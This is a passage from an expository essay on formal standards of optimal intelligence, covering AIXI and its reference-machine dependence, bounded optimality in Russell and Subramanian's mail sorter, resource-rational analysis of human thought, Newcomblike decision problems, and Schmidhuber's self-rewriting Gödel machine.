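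Each cycle takes a computation time of about *t* × 2^*l*. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, about the length of a 37-character line of text. Each additional bit doubles the computation time.

AIXI*tl* also doesn't meet the time limit it imposes on its competitors. In the terms of the baking contest, it beats every baker who has one oven by using 2^*l* ovens. Hutter had hoped for more. In 2000 he wrote that the best imaginable result would be an agent that runs within the limit and is at least as intelligent as every other agent that does, but that such an agent may not exist under his ordering. (Which program is best for a given machine is the question that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took up.)

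### Speed, intelligence and an upper bound

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), a reply to Chalmers, argues that thinking faster is different from being more intelligent. So faster computers may not lead straight to optimal minds, even if computing power is all that separates a real agent from AIXI.

Suppose a whole society lives inside a computer, and someone makes the computer run twice as fast. Its members think twice as fast, but everything around them also happens twice as fast. The only difference they would notice is that the world outside would seem to have slowed down, and their decisions would be no better than before.

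Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, though Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from a limited amount of information. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision and less time to think about it. Hutter also considers two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs, one of them faster. He asks whether the faster one is more intelligent and finds no clear boundary.

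The answer depends on the standard of optimality. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns, so the agent can take as long as it needs. Two programs with the same outputs get the same score, even if one takes a second and the other a century. A standard with a time limit would score them differently. Hutter's distinction is fair, but it is persuasive partly because the score ignores speed.

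His argument for an upper bound uses the same score. In a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe, one can play a strategy that never loses, and nobody can play more intelligently than that, however fast they think. According to the theory, the real world is similar in this respect. Every agent's score lies between 0 and 1, and AIXI's is the maximum, so the Legg–Hutter scale has a top, unlike Prinz's series of minds. Computable agents could get closer and closer to AIXI's score without reaching it.

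Hutter doesn't think this settles whether intelligence can explode. If a score I approaches 1, you could measure intelligence by 1/(1−I) instead. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the new measure has no upper limit. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a player who improves from 0.99 to 0.999 doesn't seem ten times better. But he allows that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide who survives, just as a split second can decide a race. He also doubts that humans are already near the top of the scale, but says he can't rule it out.

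Hutter expects that if intelligent programs compete for resources and more computing power keeps becoming available, selection will push them towards AIXI, until their society consists of agents that fall short of it only for lack of computing power. This is close to the claim that a tool-building AI would eventually arrive at optimal minds, but his reasons don't fully support his conclusion. An agent can beat its current competitors in the current world without being good in all computable environments. Bacteria, for example, are very successful at surviving and replicating, as Hutter himself says.

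### The choice of weights

The score also depends on the reference machine, and a small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are only two environments, and two agents earn these rewards in them:

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If A has a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of 1/3, agent 1 scores 0.67 and agent 2 scores 0.47. If the weights are reversed, agent 2 wins by 0.63 to 0.43. At equal weights they tie at 0.55. Under the 2^(−K) rule, A has twice the weight of B when its shortest program is one bit shorter than B's. A slightly different programming language could make A's shortest program one bit longer than B's instead, and agent 2 would then count as more intelligent.

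The choice of language hardly matters for some purposes. A program written for one machine will run on another if you add a translator, so switching machines changes complexity by at most the length of the translator. If these weights are used only to predict a computable sequence, a worse machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol even when it guesses wrong, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior makes an action look terrible, it may never try that action and learn that it was fine.

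Leike and Hutter's main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. It uses any computable policy, such as always turning left, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy. After a single deviation, the environment gives zero reward forever, which they call "hell". They define a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight, say 99 per cent, and shares the remaining 1 per cent among all the usual environments.

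An AIXI built on this machine calculates that deviating has a 99 per cent chance of zero reward. It can therefore expect at most about 0.01 from deviating, even if every other environment would give the maximum of 1. If it keeps turning left, it can expect whatever reward that normally brings, so it deviates only if that reward is about 0.01 or less. As long as it obeys, it never gets any evidence that hell doesn't exist, because the hell environment behaves just like the normal ones until the agent deviates.

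The dogma can make AIXI do worse than chance. Suppose the task is to predict a string of ones and zeros, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third one right. AIXI will stick to this policy and earn 1/3 on average, though it could earn 1/2 by tossing a coin. An AIXI that cares only about the next reward is immune, because the threat concerns only later rewards. Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior*, which scrambles the effects of actions so that an AIXI with a finite lifetime has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

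So an AIXI with a bad reference machine can get close to the lowest possible score when its performance is measured with a different machine. This result appears in the paper under the heading "Some AIXIs are Stupid". Conversely, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine by which that policy scores almost as high as possible.

Avoiding such perverse machines is reasonable advice, but it is hard to turn into a rule. You might require that the machine can run programs written for some standard machine with only a few extra bits, but the dogmatic machine in the example needs only seven. You might also require that the standard machine can run the dogmatic one's programs with few extra bits, but then you have to say which machine is standard. Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by looking at how many extra bits machines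 need to simulate each other. His attempt failed because the balance he was looking for doesn't exist.

#### Optimality without weights

Some definitions of "best" don't use weights. For example, a policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy has it if the class of environments includes all computable ones.

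Suppose policy Q beats policy P in this sense. Then P and Q must act differently after some history. We can construct an environment that produces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does what P does, and 0 forever to any other agent. A program can simulate this environment, so it is in the class, and P does better in it than Q. This contradicts the assumption that Q beats P. Since P could be any policy, no policy ever loses to another by this test, so passing it is no evidence that a policy is good.

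Another idea is to require that an agent eventually do about as well as possible in whatever environment it is in. Laurent Orseau showed in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI fails this test because it can stop exploring too early. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an agent using a method called Thompson sampling passes in a certain average sense, whichever reference machine is used. This agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again.

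This is probably not what anyone means by an optimal mind. An agent that explores enough to pass the test will sometimes do things it has good reason to think are disastrous. The test also compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current situation. An agent trapped in an inescapable pit is therefore doing as well as possible, since nothing it does makes any difference. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good criterion would be, and conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of reference machine.

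### No free lunch

A more general objection is that no mind can be best, because no mind is better than any other on average. In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved several results of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods of learning or searching perform equally well.

Suppose a hidden rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. There are eight such rules, all equally likely. A learner finds out that the rule assigns 0 to both 1 and 2, and has to predict what it assigns to 3. Two rules fit, one that assigns 0 to 3 and one that assigns 1. Any prediction therefore has a 50% chance of being right, so an experienced scientist would do no better than someone who always expects the pattern to break.

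The usual reply is that the real world isn't a uniform draw from all possible problems. In a uniform draw, almost everything is noise. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million bits can be compressed by more than ten bits, because each string needs its own program and there are too few short ones. Photographs, weather records and novels compress easily. In a world with that much regularity, a learner that looks for patterns will usually beat one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter couldn't have used a uniform draw anyway, since no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many environments.

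This reply shows convincingly that some minds can be better than others in worlds like ours. But it doesn't show that 2^(−K) is the right way to weight those worlds, and the best mind can differ between weightings that all give more weight to regular worlds.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, draws a stronger conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He argues that "general" is undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop counting as general. Such a change has little effect on the system's average score. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving one per cent of the weight from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.01. But a small change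 in the average can still determine whether a system clears a threshold, or which of two systems comes first. In the earlier example, agents 1 and 2 tie when the environments have equal weight, so even a tiny shift in the weights makes one of them "best" while barely changing their scores.

Although AIXI is best on average across environments, other agents could do better on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* says that you wouldn't want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because AIXI would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's driving system would drive better, although it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Someone who wants the best mind for Earth would therefore want one that already knew a great deal about Earth, rather than AIXI with its original prior. A builder would have to acquire this knowledge before supplying it.

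### An agent outside its own world

So far the agent and its environment have been separate things that exchange signals. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. Events in the game can't change how the player thinks.

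A real AI runs on a computer that is part of the world. Someone can unplug the computer, copy it or change its program, and the AI could do these things to itself. AIXI can't represent this. It could consider building another agent, which would be one more object in its environment, and Hutter thinks it probably would build one if descendants helped it get reward. But it can't consider rewriting itself, because it assumes its own policy is fixed.

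Other agents cause a related problem. AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself isn't computable. If two AIXIs meet, each is in an environment that contains an incomputable agent, so neither considers the environment it is actually in. Each one's prior therefore lacks what game theorists call a "grain of truth", which is some positive probability on the truth.

The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call such an agent joint AIXI. They consider a very simple environment, in which the reward equals the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never properly learns this rule. The sequence may be too irregular for any program to generate, which makes the agent's predictions of the rewards less accurate too. If the agent rescales its probabilities so that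 they add up to one, it learns every environment of this kind in which nothing is random.

An adversary chose the actions in the negative result, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

They prefer an approach that uses *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if that program can consult the same device. This could create a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering such questions at random. Reflective oracles allow AIXI-like agents to be part of the environments they reason about, and Leike used them in his thesis to solve the grain-of-truth problem. A program can also approximate one such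 oracle with guesses that eventually settle, and no one has shown as much for the original AIXI.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on these oracles to define agents that are uncertain about themselves. Such an agent gives weights to whole universes that contain it, rather than to environments, and predicts both its observations and its own actions. Simple universes again get more weight. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent starts out expecting that others may resemble it.

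This changes what the agent should do. Suppose it plays a game against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its opponent as a separate part of the environment will defect, because defecting gives it two more points if the copy cooperates and one more if the copy defects. An agent that knows its copy will make the same choice can get only 3 points or 1, so it cooperates.

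Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it causes, and recommends defecting. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by how good it would be to learn that you had taken it, and recommends cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential theory for embedded agents, and an agent that cooperates does score higher against its copy. But a defender of causal decision theory would reply that an agent can't choose whether it has a copy that cooperates, and that defecting always scores higher given what the copy does. So although tasks, a scoring rule and permitted resources were enough to define optimality for agents outside their environments, people who agree on all three can still disagree about which policy is best for an agent inside its environment.

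These embedded agents still have unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as the main weakness of the reflective version, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. Much of what a real system could gain by rewriting itself is speed or efficiency, which an agent with unlimited computation doesn't need.

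## Russell and Subramanian's best program for a given machine

AIXI*tl* outperforms every agent that stays within its limits on time and length, but it exceeds those limits itself. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* proposed a standard that applies the same limits to the best program as to its competitors. For a given machine, environment and goal, a program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that runs on that machine does better in that environment.

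Russell and Subramanian arrived at this idea by rejecting some older ideals. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given what it has observed. No real agent can do this in an interesting environment, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes in the meantime. AI researchers often settled for programs that eventually find the action that would have been right when the program started computing. A chess program of this kind will choose the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

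Good suggested that an agent should consider the time thinking takes when it decides what to think about. But that decision takes thought too, and can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid this difficulty by comparing whole programs. Any time a program wastes deciding what to think about already lowers its score.

### The definition

In symbols, the best program is

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

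- M is the machine, with its particular speed and memory, and L_M is the set of all programs it can run.
- l is one of those programs.
- Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results when M runs l: which action comes out at each moment, if any, after each history of observations. On a slower machine, the same program is a different agent, because its actions come later.
- E is the environment.
- U is the goal, written as a rule that gives a score to everything that happens in the environment. It belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain it.
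- V is the score that U gives to what this agent brings about in E. If the designer isn't sure which environment the agent will face, V is an average weighted by probability.
- "argmax" means the program for which V is highest.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. The memory holds 2²⁶ bits, about 67 million, so there are 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them can't play chess, but because the number is finite, at least one program must have the highest expected score against a given set of grandmasters.

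There is always a best program among those that fit on one machine, although several may tie. This differs from the case of AIXI, where for any computable agent, another computable agent scores slightly higher.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian proved their results for an automated mail sorter because chess was too hard for them to solve. The machine reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It scores 1 for the correct bin and 0 for a wrong one, and it can also send a letter to a reject bin. If it is still reading when the next letter arrives, it must act on its best answer so far.

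The machine has a collection of address readers, which are neural networks with known running times and accuracies. A program is a list of readers to run in order. When time runs out, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate reader that has finished.

The best program depends on the kind of time pressure. If the deadline is fixed and known, the machine should run only the most accurate reader that can finish in time. If each second carries the same penalty, it should run only the reader with the highest accuracy after subtracting its time penalty. But if the deadline is unpredictable, running several readers in sequence can do better than running any single one.

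Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine scores nothing if it arrives before the machine has an answer. A fast reader takes 2 seconds and is right 40 per cent of the time, while a slow reader takes 4 seconds and is right 60 per cent of the time. The fast reader alone scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the slow reader alone scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the machine runs the fast reader and then the slow one, it has the fast reader's answer after 2 seconds and the slow reader's better answer after 6 seconds, so it scores 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.40.

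Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with 40 networks to choose from. The sorter performed best overall at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best list scored about 7 per cent higher than the best single network, with no extra computing power. The list's advantage grew when the gaps between letters became less regular.

The proof covers only programs that run these readers one after another, so a program with a better way to read handwriting could outperform the "optimal" sorter on the same machine.

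### A faster machine can change the winner

Suppose a quick program earns 0.7 after 1 second, a careful program earns 1.0 after 5 seconds, and each second costs 0.1. Then suppose both programs move to a machine that is five times faster:

| | Quick program | Careful program |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.60 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Machine five times faster | 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.68 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.90 |

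The quick program scores higher on the original machine, but the careful one scores higher on the faster machine, as it would on any machine more than a third faster than the original. Changing the goal can also change which program is best. If the penalty for each second is less than 0.075, the careful program scores higher even on the original machine.

A program is therefore optimal only for a particular machine, environment and goal. If a builder finds the best program for its machine and then designs a better machine, it has to search again. The old program still works, and even scores higher than before, but a different program is now best. If the builder can also choose the machine, the standard has to cap something else, such as energy or money, unless physics already sets a limit.

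How often the best program changes from one machine to another is an open question. Russell and Subramanian speculate that, on machines that are neither very small nor very powerful, good designs will stay good over a fairly wide range of speeds and sizes. They are less confident about agents that learn. A learning agent with a small program may have no stable best design, and may have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

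#### Optimal up to a constant

To get results that depend less on the exact machine, they also define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l has it if there is some fixed number k such that l, on a machine k times faster, does at least as well as any rival on the original machine, in every sufficiently complex class of environments. For every program l′, and every level of complexity n above some threshold,

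V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

Here kM is the faster machine, and V\* is a program's lowest score in any environment of complexity n.

The number k has to stay the same as the problems get bigger. A sorting method that always takes three times as many steps as the best one passes with k = 3. The slow sorting method that needed a trillion steps for a million records fails, because to keep up with the best one it would need a machine about 50,000 times faster for a million records and about 33 million times faster for a billion.

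This weaker property makes it possible to build a program that copes with any deadline. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then those for two, four and eight seconds, doubling the deadline each time and keeping the latest answer. If an interruption comes after 4.1 seconds, the original machine has completed only the first two stages. A machine four times faster has completed the first four, which take 15 seconds on the original machine and 3.75 on the faster one. Its answer is therefore at least as good as any program could have produced on the original machine in 4.1 seconds. The same arithmetic works for any later interruption, so k = 4 is always enough.

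However, the definition doesn't limit k. If k is 1,000, a program can be asymptotically optimal and still take about 17 minutes to do what the best program does in one second. Russell and Subramanian say that such a program is basically "along the right lines", which is useful to know but much weaker than being the best possible.

### Finding the best program and knowing that you have

The proof shows that a best program exists but doesn't identify it. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they were "not yet ready to announce" the identity of the best chess program for the 8-megabyte computer.

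The best program is computable, unlike AIXI, because a timed game lasts only a finite number of machine steps, so the halting problem doesn't arise. A builder with a perfect simulation of the opponents could play every program against them and keep the winner. But there are far too many programs to test. A builder that tested a trillion programs a second for a trillion years would get through fewer than 10³² of them, and the total is a number with 20 million digits.

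A builder does much better if it knows something about the structure of the problem. The mail sorter's 40 networks give about a trillion lists to compare, even after excluding those that run a less accurate network after a more accurate one. Russell and Subramanian's method instead builds the best list from shorter ones. The work grows in proportion to the networks' total running time multiplied by the square of the number of networks. If the running times are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, the method takes very roughly 1.3 million steps. Measuring the running times in millionths of a second would multiply that by a million. They also cite John Binder's result that if a method can get information about the deadline only by looking up its probability at individual times, the number of look-ups grows exponentially in the worst case.

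A builder may also have to learn from examples how accurate each reader is. Russell and Subramanian prove that with enough examples, the resulting program will probably fall short of the best by at most ε + 2ε_q, where ε is how far the learned readers fall short of the best readers with the same running times, and ε_q is the largest error in estimating their accuracy. The second error counts twice because the builder may overrate the list it chooses and underrate the one it should have chosen. If both errors are at most 1 per cent, the shortfall is at most 3 per cent, so a builder can sometimes know that its program is close to the best even if it hasn't found the best one.

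Without a theorem like this, a builder has to rely on testing. Suppose one chess program wins 51 per cent of its games against a group of opponents and another wins 50 per cent. The builder would need roughly 20,000 games from each to be fairly confident which is better. Even then, an untried program might be better than both.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, points out in The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence* that nobody knows whether today's language models achieve 1 per cent or 90 per cent of what is physically possible on their chips. If it is 90 per cent, a builder that improves only the software will soon reach the hardware's limit, but if it is 1 per cent, there may be many better programs for the existing hardware.

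### Human thought as a test

Evolution and lifetime learning are also builders in a loose sense, and if bounded optimality is a useful idea, it might describe the minds they produce. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose studying human thought this way. A researcher defines the problem that some part of the mind solves, makes assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much time and effort they take, and works out the best strategy. The researcher then compares this strategy with what people do and revises the assumptions if they don't match.

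The best strategy maximises the expected value of the result minus the value of the time and effort spent on it. It will often be a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that sometimes gives wrong answers. For example, a person who takes the first acceptable flat instead of viewing every flat in the city may be using time well. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have mostly solved this optimisation problem already, and don't think people solve it in their heads.

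In experiments on planning, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, but they agreed with the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. These figures are compatible because many strategies can score almost as well as the best one.

People also sometimes think too much. In one common experiment, they watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right, trying to earn as many points per second as they can. They tend to gather more information before answering than the best strategy requires.

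I think the most impressive result is one where the theory came first. People chose between bets whose payoffs were hidden until clicked. When stakes were low and one outcome was much likelier than the others, a computer search found a strategy that psychologists hadn't described. It checks only the payoffs for the likeliest outcome and takes the first bet that looks good enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy on the kind of problem it suited.

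A researcher could make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing the right assumptions about the brain's limits. For example, they could explain a careless mistake by assuming that attention takes a lot of effort. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge this risk and call revising assumptions a double-edged sword. They reply that the brain's limits are real and measurable, which makes the models testable. Researchers should therefore measure those limits separately where they can, and judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it wasn't built to explain. Lieder and Griffiths also admit that the limits are still hard to measure.

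In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that the approach uses different limits for different abilities, with time for decisions, storage for memory and effort for language. They recommend using one limit throughout, a cap on how much information a mental representation can carry. In another commentary, Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues doubt that the calculation makes sense for many real choices. Someone deciding whom to marry, for example, can't put trustworthy probabilities on the outcomes. Lieder and Griffiths responded to their critics in *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, where they describe their approach as an advance in method. This is a more modest claim than that people are optimal, and in their original article they say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

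The experiments are encouraging for bounded optimality as a way of studying minds, because they suggest that a builder with no foresight can get fairly close to the best strategy for small, well-defined tasks. But they treat the brain as fixed, and a person could make perfect use of a human brain and still think far less well than a mind on better hardware.

### Abilities that compete

Bounded optimality needs a single score, but a mind has many abilities, and on a fixed machine they may compete. Suppose four designs fit on the same computer, and each gets a mark out of 100 for chess and for translation:

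| | Chess | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 90 | 40 |
| Design B | 70 | 70 |
| Design C | 40 | 90 |
| Design D | 60 | 60 |

D is never the best choice, because B is better at both tasks. Choosing among A, B and C means giving up some of one ability to get more of the other. Economists call such a set of options a *frontier*. As with the weights on AIXI's environments, the winner depends on how much each ability counts. B wins if they count equally, and A wins if chess counts for 80 per cent.

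Some trade-offs of this kind probably exist in the brain. Lieder and Griffiths discuss models in which two skills share internal representations. Learning one skill then helps with the other, so learning is faster, but the skills interfere when the mind tries to use both at once. A design with separate representations would be better at multitasking but slower to learn.

Putting A and C on the same machine and switching between them avoids the trade-off if there is enough memory for both. If there isn't, each has to shrink, and the machine also needs a way to choose between them. Lieder and Griffiths give a similar reason why people don't have a separate heuristic for every situation.

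In *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, from The Technium, Kelly pictures the possible minds as a rugged landscape where each hill is a type of intelligence and height shows how good a mind is at that type. A mind at the top of one hill can be stuck there, in the kind of dead end that Chalmers discussed, while a less perfect but more flexible mind might reach a higher hill. Kelly also suggests that the ability to build better minds could come in uneven steps, so that a mind could build a smarter one that couldn't build a still smarter one.

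A builder stuck in this way can still create the conditions in which a greater mind evolves, as Kelly describes. This is close to Ashby's variation and selection, and it makes the inability of any existing mind to design a better one weaker evidence that none will appear.

The natural reply to Kelly is that greater general ability may improve many skills at once. Better memory, faster learning or a better way of checking one's own work would help with chess, translation and most other tasks. The table shows how this can be true even if abilities trade off against each other. A builder that starts with D can improve both marks by moving to B. It has to choose between them only once it reaches the frontier, and a better machine may move the whole frontier outwards.

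I think this reply is right about improvement, and there may be a lot of room for it. But it doesn't show that a mind could be optimal at everything. On the machine in the table, no design scores 90 for both chess and translation, however good the builder is. Kelly's picture is also a conjecture. He says we are totally ignorant of what the landscape looks like, so he can't say whether its hills are separate peaks or slopes of one big mountain.

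### Environments that react to the program

So far the environment has responded only to what the agent does, but other people and machines may also respond to what they know about the agent's program. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, and the records show that careful days go better. The company then makes every car drive carefully every day. Drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting in front of them. Careful driving now takes much longer and loses some of its safety benefits, which the random trial could not have shown.

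The classic case is *Newcomb's problem*. You may take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box. Otherwise it left the box empty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the problem as a conflict between two principles. Whatever is in the opaque box, you get $1,000 more by taking both. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000.

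Bell and colleagues turn this into a problem for a learning program. The predictor knows the probability p that the program will take one box. On average, taking one box then earns 10p and taking both earns 5 + 10p. Taking both is always better by 5. But a program that takes one box with probability p earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when p = 1. The best program always takes one box and earns 10, while one that always takes both earns 5.

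Many learning programs keep an estimate of how much each action earns and increasingly choose the action with the higher estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program keeps trying both actions and its estimates become accurate, it can't settle on always taking one box. At any given p, its estimate for taking both boxes is higher, so it takes both more often and p falls. A builder that trains its successor this way can therefore end up with a program that earns half as much as the best one.

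In other problems of this type, the best program has to be unpredictable. In *Death in Damascus*, you choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who can predict your policy, waits in the city where he expects you to be. You earn 10 if you survive and nothing if you meet him. Going to Damascus with probability p earns 20p(1 − p) on average, which is zero if you always choose the same city and highest, at 5, if you toss a fair coin.

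There may even be no best policy. For example, an environment could give a reward equal to the probability with which the agent chooses "left", but no reward if that probability is exactly 1. The agent can get 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999, but for every policy there is a better one. A best program still exists under Russell and Subramanian's definition, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, and one of them chooses "left" with the probability closest to 1 without reaching it.

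#### Which problems are fair?

An environment that can inspect a program could also penalize it for an irrelevant feature. It might give no reward to any program that contains the word "chess" or uses a particular theory of rational choice. If a standard of optimality includes environments like these, they may determine which program counts as optimal.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, try to exclude such cases by asking whether a problem is fair. Roughly, a problem is fair if the outcome depends on what an agent does or would do, and not on how it reaches its decisions. Newcomb's problem is fair by this test, since the predictor responds only to which boxes you would take. They accept that no decision theory does best in every scenario, but claim that theirs does well in fair ones. An agent following their theory treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical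 function and asks which output would lead to the best result. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on the same function, so the agent takes one box.

The idea of fairness is appealing, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of it. The self-driving car shows why one may be hard to find. Other drivers respond to how the car would behave, which seems fair, but they also prefer cars that are simple enough to predict. Two programs that behave identically could then get different treatment if one is easier to understand.

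Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) also built environments of this kind for testing agents, described in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*. The environments simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done in other situations. The researchers argue that an agent can do well on average across many such environments only if it reflects on its own behaviour.

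Programs that can read each other's code raise a related problem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) discusses FairBot, a program that plays a game in which it can cooperate with or defect against another program whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each can find such a proof, and both cooperate. The second would earn more by defecting while the first cooperates, but if it were going to defect, the first could not have proved that it would cooperate. For the same reason, no program can get FairBot to cooperate and then defect against it.

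In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes because the person choosing can't change what is in them. A builder can affect the contents if it writes its successor's program before the predictor examines that program, so even a causal decision theorist should then write a program that takes one box. If the predictor made its forecast earlier, by studying the builder, decision theorists would again disagree about which program to write.

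## The Gödel machine and agents that rewrite their own code

A builder that writes its successor's program has to decide whether the new program is better than the old one. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a strict rule for this decision. His machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. He named the machine after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves.

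### How the machine works

The design has four parts:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment, such as a standard learning algorithm. This program doesn't have to be good.
2. It also has a list of axioms, statements that it accepts without proof. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what each action costs, how the environment may react, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the machine's own initial code. They also define its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect during the rest of its life.
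3. A proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile.
4. When the searcher finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The code can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since programs that print their own text exist.

Before it switches at time t, the machine must prove that

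u(switch at t) > u(don't switch at t)

where u is the expected utility. The right-hand side includes everything the old program might still achieve, and the old program contains a proof searcher that could find something better later.

Suppose a machine has 100 steps left and earns 1 point per step. It has found rewrite A, which earns 2 points per step but saves time by deleting the proof searcher, so no further rewrite can follow. If it keeps searching, it will take another 60 steps to find rewrite B, which earns 3 points per step. Switching to A now earns 200 points, while waiting for B earns 60 + 40 × 3 = 180, so the machine should switch. If B were only 20 steps away, waiting would earn 20 + 80 × 3 = 260, so the machine should keep searching.

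The searcher tests programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more running time. If there are 100 possible instructions, a program of ten instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the running time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search takes about 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber points out that the factor of 10²⁰ doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, and that the machine can replace its searcher with a faster one. But the machine has to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that replacement.

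Some proofs are short, as in Schmidhuber's example of a machine that starts out as AIXI*tl* in a world where pressing a lever always earns the maximum reward. AIXI*tl* has an enormously long set-up phase, but with suitable axioms the machine can quickly prove that it should stop setting up and press the lever.

### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The proof takes only a few lines because the machine makes a rewrite only after proving that this is true of it.

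The theorem does rule out the common mistake of taking a small gain that prevents a larger one. A builder that accepts any improvement can make this mistake, as it would have by choosing rewrite A when B was only 20 steps away. The comparison also covers all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof that its new program will be good at improving itself.

But "optimal" here is relative to the utility function, the axioms and what the machine can prove. If the designers write down the wrong goal, the machine makes the best rewrites for that goal. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, but strictly the theorem also needs them to be true. If an axiom sets a robot's battery life at 100 hours when it is really ten, it may not contradict any other axiom, yet it could lead the robot to prove that a disastrous rewrite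 is worthwhile.

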